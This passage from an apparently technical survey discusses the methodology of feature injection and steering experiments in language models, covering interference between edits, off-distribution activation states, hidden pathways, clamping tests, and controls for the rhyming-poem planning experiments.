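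Experiments with two steering vectors have had mixed results. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested, and that one trait often dominated. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) had more success on four models by adding each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. Its vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) were nearly at right angles to each other, which may be why they interfered less. But the first study suggests that placing vectors at different layers can make the output incoherent, so researchers can't assume either arrangement will work without testing it.

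When the edits are at different layers, the earlier one can also change the activations that the later one acts on. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers find each steering vector using the model's unedited activations. Once an earlier vector has changed those activations, a later one may no longer match its intended trait. The same could happen to a feature injected in a late layer after a large edit in an early one.

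According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering with a feature also strengthens other features whose decoder vectors are close to its own. If these neighbours promote the same behaviour, a lower steering strength is enough to produce it. In the paper's refusal tests, a feature with many close neighbours made the model refuse at a much lower strength than an isolated feature did. A low crossover strength may therefore reflect the combined effect of the injected feature and its neighbours rather than the importance of that feature alone.

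### Detecting interference in an experiment

The most direct check is to list every feature that changes after the injection, including those outside the hypothesized circuit. The researcher then compares the injected run with unedited runs on the original and source prompts. For a feature at a matching token, four patterns are especially useful:

| Original run | Source run | Injected run | Likely explanation |
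|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | On | Expected result of the injected concept |
| On | Off | Off | Intended competition |
| Off | Off | On | Possible interference |
| On | On | Off | Possible interference |

On the Dallas prompt, "say Sacramento" should follow the first pattern and "say Austin" the second. The feature for the requested capital should stay on in all three runs. If a sheet music feature comes on only after the injection, it follows the third pattern and is worth investigating.

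The table identifies only possible signs of interference, because a feature can appear in it for other reasons. A model given evidence for both Texas and California might activate a feature for comparisons between places, which would be absent from both natural runs. The transcoder may also be less accurate on the edited state than on a natural one. To test whether a feature in the table affects the answer, the researcher can repeat the injection while holding that feature at its value from the original run. If the model still answers "Sacramento", the answer doesn't depend on that feature.

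Counting the features that change gives a rough measure of how far an injection's effects spread. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four open models and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. Duan then divided the count by the size of the change in the logits, since a feature with a strong effect on the output usually changes more of these later features too. This measure includes intended effects, so it is better for comparing candidate features than for judging a single injection.

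Duan also tested whether side effects can be predicted before steering. In GPT-2 small, steering features with more crowded decoder directions changed a larger number of later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor was how strongly a feature's direction affects the logits. Predictions were weakest for Gemma-2-2B, which many of the open replications of circuit injections used. Crowding is therefore a useful warning sign in some models, but researchers still need to check what steering changed.

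Repeating the injection at lower doses helps to separate the main effect from side effects. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that side effects eventually overwhelm the intended effect as steering strength increases, and that the usable range depends on the model and the method. In the worked example, both unrelated features crossed their thresholds at dose 10. If the answer changes to "Sacramento" at dose 8, neither crossing can have caused it. If it changes only at dose 11, the crossings may have caused the change, and the researcher can check by repeating the run with both features held at their original values.

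## Internal states the model does not reach by itself

An injection can put a model into an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state that ordinary text would not produce. This problem is broader than interference between particular features. Even if the edited model gives the predicted answer, such as "Sacramento", it may have used a mechanism that it never uses on natural prompts.

### Extreme values and unnatural combinations

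One way to reach an off-distribution state is to give a single feature an extreme value, which moves the residual stream further in that feature's direction than it ever goes without intervention. Some of the values researchers use may be this extreme.

The other way to create such a state is to combine feature values that are individually normal but rarely occur together. For example, a researcher might set the California feature to 4, its natural level on the Oakland prompt, while the features for the city of Dallas stay active. Few sentences would produce both values at the same token.

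Grant and colleagues show how easily an intervention can produce a state the model does not reach by itself. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Their proof concerns copying individual coordinates between states, but moving one feature while leaving the rest in place carries the same risk.

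Language models respond differently to unnatural combinations of features. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) took real states from an early layer of GPT-2 small and replaced each active feature with another of similar rarity, with the same activation strength. They then moved each original state towards its synthetic version in 100 small steps and recorded when the final layer changed most sharply. On average, this happened at step 50, compared with step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random points. When they also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the others, the average fell to step 43.

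Small disturbances to a real state hardly affect the final layer, which suggests that the model corrects minor errors. This stability was weaker around even the better synthetic states, so keeping every feature within its usual range isn't enough to make a state natural. But an injected state should usually be closer to a natural one than these were, because an injection adds one or a few features, whereas the experiment replaced all the active ones.

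Replacing a state with its dictionary reconstruction moves it away from natural states before any feature is injected. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, compared 50,000 reconstructed states from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with real ones. The Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of points differ in their averages and spread, was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real states. This is another reason to add only the injected feature's contribution to the original state, which preserves the reconstruction error.

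### Steered states match no prompt

If a state counts as natural only when some prompt produces it exactly, nearly every steering edit produces an unnatural state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely (with probability 1), no prompt produces the same activations without steering. A model with a limited prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, so its natural states are separate points in a continuous space. A shift away from one point has practically no chance of landing exactly on another. Even a vector designed to match another prompt at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

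An algorithm tested on three small open models works backwards from activations to prompts. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations every time. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When forced to accept the closest match at each position, it usually returned the original prompt.

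Requiring an injected state to exactly match one that a prompt can produce is too strict a test, because even a shift too small to affect the output would fail it. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. Their theorem also assumes that the researcher adds the vector at every token, while many injections edit only one. Still, the result means that a researcher can't defend an injection by assuming that some prompt would have produced the same state, and instead has to show that the difference doesn't matter for the claim.

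### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it does not affect later computation. Suppose the next layer reads the residual stream only through the encoder vector (0.5, 0.5). Adding (3, −3) moves the state a long way but changes the pre-activation by 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0. If later computation uses only the sign of a number, changing that number from 2 to 9 is also harmless.

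A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output under an intervention. This pathway may produce the predicted answer and so appear to confirm the hypothesis, even though the hypothesized mechanism played no part.

Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that an injected feature can change the answer, a hidden pathway is acceptable. If the claim is that the model normally identifies a state before naming its capital, the same pathway makes the result misleading. It would also undermine a claim that the feature's absence explains the original output, because the feature might not have the same effect when it activates naturally.

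### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which every step is visible. Its state has four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and feeds three units. Each is a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs. A positive score means class A and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural inputs.

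The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The difference between them is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to a class-B state should turn it into class A, much as a concept vector should add its concept. The results are:

| Input | State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
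| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both edited inputs as class A, so someone looking only at the answers would count two successes. In case 2, the change comes from unit 1, which is also active on a natural class-A input. In case 1, it comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. Since the network never uses unit 3 to recognise natural class-A inputs, the success in case 1 doesn't show how it recognises them.

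Grant and colleagues then moved the edited state in case 1 to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states. Unit 3 switched off and the score fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that the effect depended on the unnatural state. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the class-A average, which scores zero. The edited state in case 2 moves to the same point, so it also loses its class-A answer, even though it had used a natural unit. Moving a state back toward the natural ones can therefore remove a genuine effect along with a spurious one.

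A hidden pathway can exist without a silent unit. In another example from the paper, a network computes *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄ and decides by the sign of *y*. On natural inputs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect the decision. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives *y* = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives *y* = −1. Copying only *h*₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which *y* = −1. The decision now matches that of the second state, although *h*₃ and *h*₄ have not changed. Each value is within its natural range, and only the combination is new. According to the paper, such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

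### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An unnatural state may appear harmless on one prompt and change the answer on another. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. To illustrate them, they extended the three-unit network with a third class, C, and a number *c* that comes from the context. The scores are now:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + *c* − 1

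The network outputs the class with the highest score, choosing A if A and B tie. For the edited class-B input in case 1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores *c* − 0.5. If *c* is 0, C scores −0.5 and the network outputs A, as intended. If *c* is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network outputs C.

None of the four natural inputs gives this answer at *c* = 0.9. Unit 3 is zero for all of them, so C scores −0.1 and can't have the highest score until *c* exceeds 1.25. The edit has made the network sensitive to a context that would not otherwise have affected it, which a researcher who tested the edit only at *c* = 0 would not have noticed.

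The same could happen in a circuit experiment on a single sentence. A swap from Texas to California might produce "Sacramento" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" but fail when the sentence begins with a remark about oil or football. Researchers cannot test every context, so success in a few makes a dormant change less likely but does not rule it out.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

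In a real language model, researchers usually don't know which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding their own pathways. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

The two tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". The researchers added 24 units to each modified model that took input from a later layer. They set each unit's threshold slightly above the highest input the unit received on any benchmark prompt, so the units stayed inactive on all these prompts and did not change the model's decisions. An intervention could still push their inputs over the threshold.

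Liu and Chen planted four types of pathway. In the first, new units affected the output directly. In the second, they drove one existing neuron, and in the third, they spread their effect over 64 neurons. The fourth type used 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values was abnormal. To find out whether a successful intervention had relied on a planted pathway, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, they called the intervention a wrong-mechanism success.

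### Why distance from natural states is a poor test

One way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the edited state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested this using the AUROC, the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway. A score below 0.5 means that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit could change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism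 often needed a larger edit.

How far an injection moves activations from their usual region may still help predict general damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a language model loses more of its capabilities as this distance grows. The assumption is plausible, since very strong injections produce garbled text. But fluent output and a small distance are not evidence that the model used its normal mechanism.

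### Clamping later units to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen had more success testing what happens after the edit. They recorded each later neuron's range on natural prompts that led to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeated the intervention, keeping every later neuron within its range. If the model's preference for the new answer largely disappeared, that preference had depended on abnormal activity.

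Their measure is

HPC = lost margin ÷ typical natural margin

where HPC stands for Hidden-Pathway Contribution and the margin is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. If clamping reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and the typical margin on natural prompts is 3, the HPC is (4 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1. If clamping increases the margin, the HPC is zero.

The three-unit network shows why clamping can work better than moving the edited state. In case 1, unit 3 outputs 0.5 but is always zero on natural class-A inputs, so clamping it to zero removes the whole score. In case 2, unit 1 is at 0.25, a value it also has on a natural class-A input, so clamping changes nothing. The test therefore distinguishes the spurious success from the one that used a natural unit.

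When a planted pathway pushed individual units outside their ranges, range clamping achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 on every model and both tasks. This is partly by design, since range clamping is meant to detect out-of-range units. Pathways that stayed within range are a harder test, and for them the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2 small, it was 0.94 for the verb task but 0.54 for the gender task.

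To detect unnatural combinations, Liu and Chen moved each later layer's activity onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours, then clamped it. This raised the AUROC for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. The test is promising but not reliable, because on the gender task the AUROC reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.48 for Qwen.

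### Searching for an effect can find the wrong mechanism

Some interventions use directions that researchers have trained to change the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction along which copying a state's value from one prompt to another produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed individual units out of range. Those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model. On the verb task, that share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 test to 76% in one Qwen test.

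In another test, DAS was prevented from using the main directions that carried the genuine information. It still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples in GPT-2 small's gender task, and the planted pathways dominated every success. So a high success rate can be poor evidence for a mechanism when the researcher has optimised the intervention for success.

Injecting a dictionary feature is less prone to this problem, because the feature's decoder vector was not trained to produce the answer. But researchers often try several features, strengths and intervention layers, then report the combination with the largest effect. This selection is a much weaker form of optimisation, but it could favour a hidden pathway for the same reason. Choosing the settings on some prompts and testing them on others would reduce the risk of a chance success, but not the risk of a hidden pathway that works on both.

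### How often it happens in unmodified models

The most reassuring result comes from the same four models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen counted how often clamping the later neurons reduced a successful intervention's effect by more than one typical natural margin. In every model and task, this happened in at most 0.8% of successes for the standard interventions, which were copying a whole state from another prompt, adding the mean difference between two groups of prompts, and using DAS directions. The rate was at most 0.2% for mean differences, which they added at up to five times their natural size. These edits are probably the closest in the study to a strong injection.

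Restricted DAS gave a less reassuring result in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers excluded only one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the verb task exceeded the threshold, including 49 of 154 in one set of tests. All the suspicious cases came from edits at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm which mechanism produced the answer.

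In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual units left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that standard interventions seldom depend on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

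The study did not inject absent dictionary features, so it doesn't give a rate for the experiments discussed here. A mean difference is computed from two sets of natural states and includes whatever normally changes between them. Injecting an absent feature adds one direction without most of the features that usually accompany it, often at several times its natural activation. Either difference could make hidden pathways more common. The test also clamped only MLP neurons at the final token. In the Dallas swap, a hidden pathway could act at the word "Dallas" and pass its result through attention without any neuron at the final token leaving its range.

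### Keeping edits close to natural states

Several methods try to keep edited activations natural, either by correcting a state after the edit or by choosing a different path to it. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, on one billion activations from a language model. To correct an edited activation, they mix it with an equal weight of noise:

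noisy state = 0.5 × edited state + 0.5 × noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. It replaces fine details with typical ones but tends to keep the larger changes, including the concept the researcher added. More noise allows a stronger correction but risks losing more of the original state.

The method was tested on 500 randomly chosen dictionary features in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model judging the output. At a given level of fluency, the corrected outputs matched the features' descriptions better than the uncorrected ones. In one example about scientific testing methods, ordinary steering made the model keep repeating a phrase, while the corrected version produced a readable sentence. Unnatural states therefore seem to explain why steering with a feature sometimes fails.

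The diffusion model's correction can improve the text without improving the circuit test. It corrects one token at one layer and does not use the clean activation from the original prompt as a guide. It might remove part of the California injection, or add other information that usually accompanies California. If it adds information, the researcher couldn't tell whether "Sacramento" came from the injected feature or the additions. Researchers using this method should compare the features active before and after the correction, and report the result both with and without it.

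Another approach is to follow the curve on which natural states lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". The average states for the seven possible answers formed a loop in the order of the week. They fitted a curve through these states and moved the model's state from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

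Suppose two days are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a circle of radius 1. The halfway point on a straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, only 0.71 from the centre. The halfway point along the circle is about (0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 1. In the experiment, steering along the curve moved probability steadily through neighbouring days. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any day. Results were similar for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a comparable difference for numerical distributions, where steering in a straight line took the predictions further from the target than following the curve did.

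Steering along a surface of natural states is relevant when a swap only partly inhibits or injects a feature, because the edited state may then lie between two natural states without resembling either. But the method is easiest to use for concepts with a natural order, and there is no obvious sequence of states between Texas and California. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from data without concept labels, which could help with concepts without a clear order. Following a surface also changes many features at once, so it tests the role of a whole representation better than that of one absent feature.

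When training an intervention, researchers can penalise unnatural states. Grant and colleagues used a penalty that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering the success rate. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2 small. On the gender task, when the planted pathways were visible in individual units, they dominated at least 98.5% of DAS successes without the penalty and under 5% with it, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the genuine directions, however, planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of the remaining successes, so a penalty can steer the search towards the model's own mechanism only if the search can use that mechanism.

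A dictionary feature's direction is already fixed, so these penalties don't apply directly to an injection, but the idea of a natural target still applies. For the Dallas swap, the target would be the average state on similar sentences about Oakland, Fresno and San Diego. The researcher can compare the injected state with that average as well as with the original Dallas state.

### Checks for an injection experiment

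The most informative check is to clamp later activity. For the Dallas swap, the researcher first collects many natural prompts whose answer is "Sacramento" because they mention a Californian city, then records the range of each MLP neuron's activation on these prompts. This is done for every layer after the intervention, at the edited token and the final token. A few dozen prompts would give ranges so narrow that normal activity would look abnormal. Liu and Chen used up to several thousand pairs of prompts.

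The researcher then repeats the swap with these neurons clamped to their ranges. Suppose the swap gives "Sacramento" a margin of 2 over "Austin", and the typical margin on the natural prompts is 4. If clamping lowers the margin to 1.8, the loss is only 5% of a typical margin and the answer stays the same. If it lowers the margin to −1, the loss is 75% and the answer returns to "Austin", so the swap depended on abnormal activity. The same clamping should have almost no effect on held-out natural prompts, and a larger effect means the ranges are too narrow. Later layers can compensate for clamping, so the lost margin is only an estimate of how much the answer depended on abnormal activity.

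A researcher can check for unnatural combinations of activations by repeating the test while moving each later layer's activations towards their nearest natural neighbours. If the answer stays the same under range clamping but changes under this correction, it may depend on a pathway that uses unnatural combinations of values within their normal ranges. Another possibility, suggested by the three-unit network, is that the correction removed a genuine effect. Applying the same correction to held-out natural prompts can help distinguish these explanations, because the answers to those prompts should not change.

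Another check isolates the unnatural part of the edit. Following Grant and colleagues, the researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states closest to the edited one and subtracts the nearest point on that surface from the edited state. The researcher then adds the remaining vector to a set of natural states and sees whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the divergence is probably harmless on those prompts. This method was inconsistent in Liu and Chen's tests, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87 for wrong-mechanism successes, so a negative result shouldn't replace the clamping test.

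To check for dormant changes, the researcher should repeat the injection in different contexts, for example by rewording the sentence, putting unrelated text before it, or asking about something other than the capital, such as the state's largest city. The features, strength and layers should stay the same across these tests, because retuning them for each prompt could hide a failure that depends on the context.

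Researchers should also report how far the injected state is from natural ones, as Grant and colleagues recommend, even though they can't identify the mechanism from this distance. Luo and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model's prediction error could be used to flag unusual activations. A high error at the chosen injection strength is a reason to try a lower strength and repeat the clamping test there.

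## Controls, success rates and failed injections

Even if an injected state is close to natural ones, the experiment is still a single edit to a single prompt. The researcher also needs to know how often the edit works, whether a different edit would have worked as well, and what to conclude when it fails. All three questions arise in Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming poems.

### The rhyming poem

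The poem is the couplet about a carrot, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated these features, which in turn promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The team hypothesized that the model picks candidate rhyme words at the line break and then writes a line that leads to one of them. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

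When the team replaced the "rabbit" and "habit" features with a "green" feature at each token in turn, only the edit at the line break affected the final word. This makes it unlikely that the "green" feature directly promotes the word "green". If it did, the edit should have worked best near the end of the line, where it had no effect.

The sweep covered only one poem, so the team also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, so the effect is not limited to the carrot poem. If they tried each feature once per poem, 70% is 35 successes out of 50, and the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%.

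In the published successes, the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". None of the eight published lines rhymes with the line before it, whereas the model's own candidates for the last word are based on the rhyme. One of the eight ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the team may have counted close synonyms as successes.

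The failures are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or that the model doesn't always plan. Either could also make an injection fail. Because injections succeeded 70% of the time, some probably worked in poems where the team would have found no plan. A success is therefore good evidence that the model can use a word placed at the line break, but weaker evidence that it had put one there itself.

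### What to compare a success rate with

An injection's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model normally does the task. Hanna and Ameisen tested features for rhyme sounds in Qwen-3 models. At the end of a couplet's first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and injected the features for another couplet's sound at a strength of 7. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with 70% for Claude, but even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time.

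The measured success rate also depends on how researchers count successes. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the poem experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, Jacopin injected "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B and counted the lines that ended in its rhyme group. The count rose from 21 of 720 lines to 38. But the model had started 703 lines with "around", and some of those lines also ended with it. Without the lines that ended in "around" itself, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

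Checking the final word also tests only part of the hypothesis that the model composes the whole line to reach that word. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much the earlier words lead to the last one. Researchers take a line ending in "trick", remove the last word and the earlier text that set the rhyme, and let the model complete the line again. If the model had written towards "trick", it should choose that word more often when completing this line than when completing one it wrote while steered towards another rhyme.

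Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test while steering Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after a line it wrote under steering than after the original line. It had carried the rhyme forward without writing the line to lead up to it.

### Control injections

Injecting a random direction of the same length tests whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer. Jacopin tried ten random directions and ten random features on each of three combinations of model and transcoder. None raised the probability of the target word above 0.00007. The real feature raised it to 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.009 in a small Qwen3 model.

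An unrelated feature injected at the same strength is a more demanding control than a random direction, since later layers are more likely to respond to it. Jacopin's first tests used prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, and the real features worked almost exclusively at the last token. But in 25 of 30 draws, random features also promoted their own favoured word most strongly at that token. The size of the effect was therefore evidence about rhyming, but its position wasn't. Claude's line break is several words before the rhyme, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to it. Injecting unrelated features at every token would show whether many features have a strong influence at the line break.

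Injecting a related feature that predicts a different answer tests whether the content of the injection matters. In the 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" and "green" led to different endings, each matching the injected word. An edit that only disrupted the original rhyme would not do this. Success on new prompts rules out the possibility that the edit works only on the prompt the researcher used to tune it.

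Another control keeps the edit the same and changes the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Jacopin ran the same injection on versions of Gemma 2 2B with random or shuffled weights. The target word became at most 99 times more likely in these versions, compared with almost 10 million times in the trained model.

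In a swap, the inhibition needs its own control. The features that Jacopin meant to inhibit were already inactive at the token where the edit worked. Giving an inactive feature a negative value adds its decoder vector with the sign reversed, which is a second edit rather than an inhibition. When Jacopin left out the negative values in three Qwen3 tests, the injection alone produced 96% of the swap's effect in one, about a third in another and about a fourteenth in the last.

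### Choices that inflate the result

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the feature labels and supernodes in advance, which kept them from regrouping features to fit the results. But they did not preregister their hypotheses, and they chose successful examples for their case studies. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse", partly because they typically use the intervention layer with the largest effect.

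Suppose a researcher tries 20 layers, and each has a 5% chance of a false success. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

The choice of feature can matter even more. In one Qwen3 test, Jacopin first injected the leading feature for a group of rhyming words, which made the target word 3.5 times more likely. Injecting a feature closer to the target word made it 33,860 times more likely. The best strength also ranged from 1 to 25 across the tests (Jacopin sets activations directly rather than multiplying a source activation). Reporting only one feature at one strength hides this variation.

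Held-out prompts correct for much of the selection bias in the success rate. The researcher divides the prompts into two sets and uses one to choose the features, token position, layers and strength. The researcher then runs the injection once with these settings on every prompt in the other set and counts all the failures. The search for settings no longer inflates the success rate, but the rate still applies only to the kind of prompts the researcher chose to study. To learn how often the whole method works, the researcher would have to draw prompts at random before computing any graphs, and also count those that yield no hypothesis to test.

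Testing every layer shows whether a reported result is typical or an isolated peak. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this for several open models. At each layer, they replaced the model's whole state at one token with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme most often at layer 33, in 63% of samples. They drew 20 samples for each of five pairs of poems. Because samples from the same pair are not independent, they based the confidence interval on the five pairs, which gave 48% to 78%. Success rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

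### Reading a failed injection

Injecting "unknown name" features into a question about Michael Jordan did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. Such a failure has at least seven possible causes, each requiring a different follow-up.

| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete features | Copy the whole state at that token and layer from the source prompt | The whole state works where the features failed |
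| Wrong layer or position | Copy the whole state at every layer and token in turn | It works, but somewhere else |
| Dose too low | Raise the strength and record later features | The next features in the circuit respond only at higher doses |
| Frozen attention | Let the model recompute its attention | The effect appears |
| Compensation by later components | Hold components outside the circuit at their original values | The effect appears once they cannot react |
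| Another route to the original output | Remove that route's contribution, then inject again | The effect appears, although holding the route at its original value had not been enough |
| False hypothesis | Run all the tests above | None produces the effect, and the tests were sensitive enough to detect it |

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot poem experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. In the description of the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", then added the resulting difference in activation to Opus's state at the line break. This worked about half the time. They suggest that the failures may occur because the plan matters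 more at a different layer, is spread over several tokens, or is reconstructed imperfectly. The whole-state tests in the table would help separate these explanations.

Jacopin used such a test to follow up the failures in Gemma 2 2B. The injection at the line break clearly took effect, since the model usually began the next line with the injected word, but the rhyme did not change. To check whether the right features were missing, Jacopin paired poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it. Copying the whole state at the line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, produced the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The difference could be due to chance, and the test could have detected a success rate as low as 1.4%. Missing features are therefore an unlikely explanation for the failure in this model.

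The two copied states did differ, so the line break carried some information about the preceding word. Ma and Rui found that larger models can also carry information at the line break without making much use of it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but replacing that state changed the rhyme substantially only in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement worked at the last word of the first line instead, at every layer. An injection at the line break in these two models would probably fail because of its position, even with perfect features.

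In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word works in early layers but becomes much less effective around layer 30, where replacing it at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui also tested the attention heads that carry the rhyme between the two positions. Replacing the outputs of one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five produced the other poem's rhyme in 46% of samples. Replacing only part of a group can therefore have almost no effect, rather than a proportionally smaller one.

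Freezing attention could also hide a rhyming circuit. Near the end of a couplet, Qwen-3's "near end of line" features make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme from there. Hanna and Ameisen found this route by studying several models' circuits. If a researcher injected these features earlier in the line with attention frozen, the features could not redirect attention to the first line's ending, so they would seem unimportant.

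### Self-repair

Later components can also reduce the effect of an edit, a behavior called self-repair. Researchers have observed it mainly in experiments where they remove a component and later ones partly preserve the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues warn that components that were inactive before an edit could also reduce its effect.

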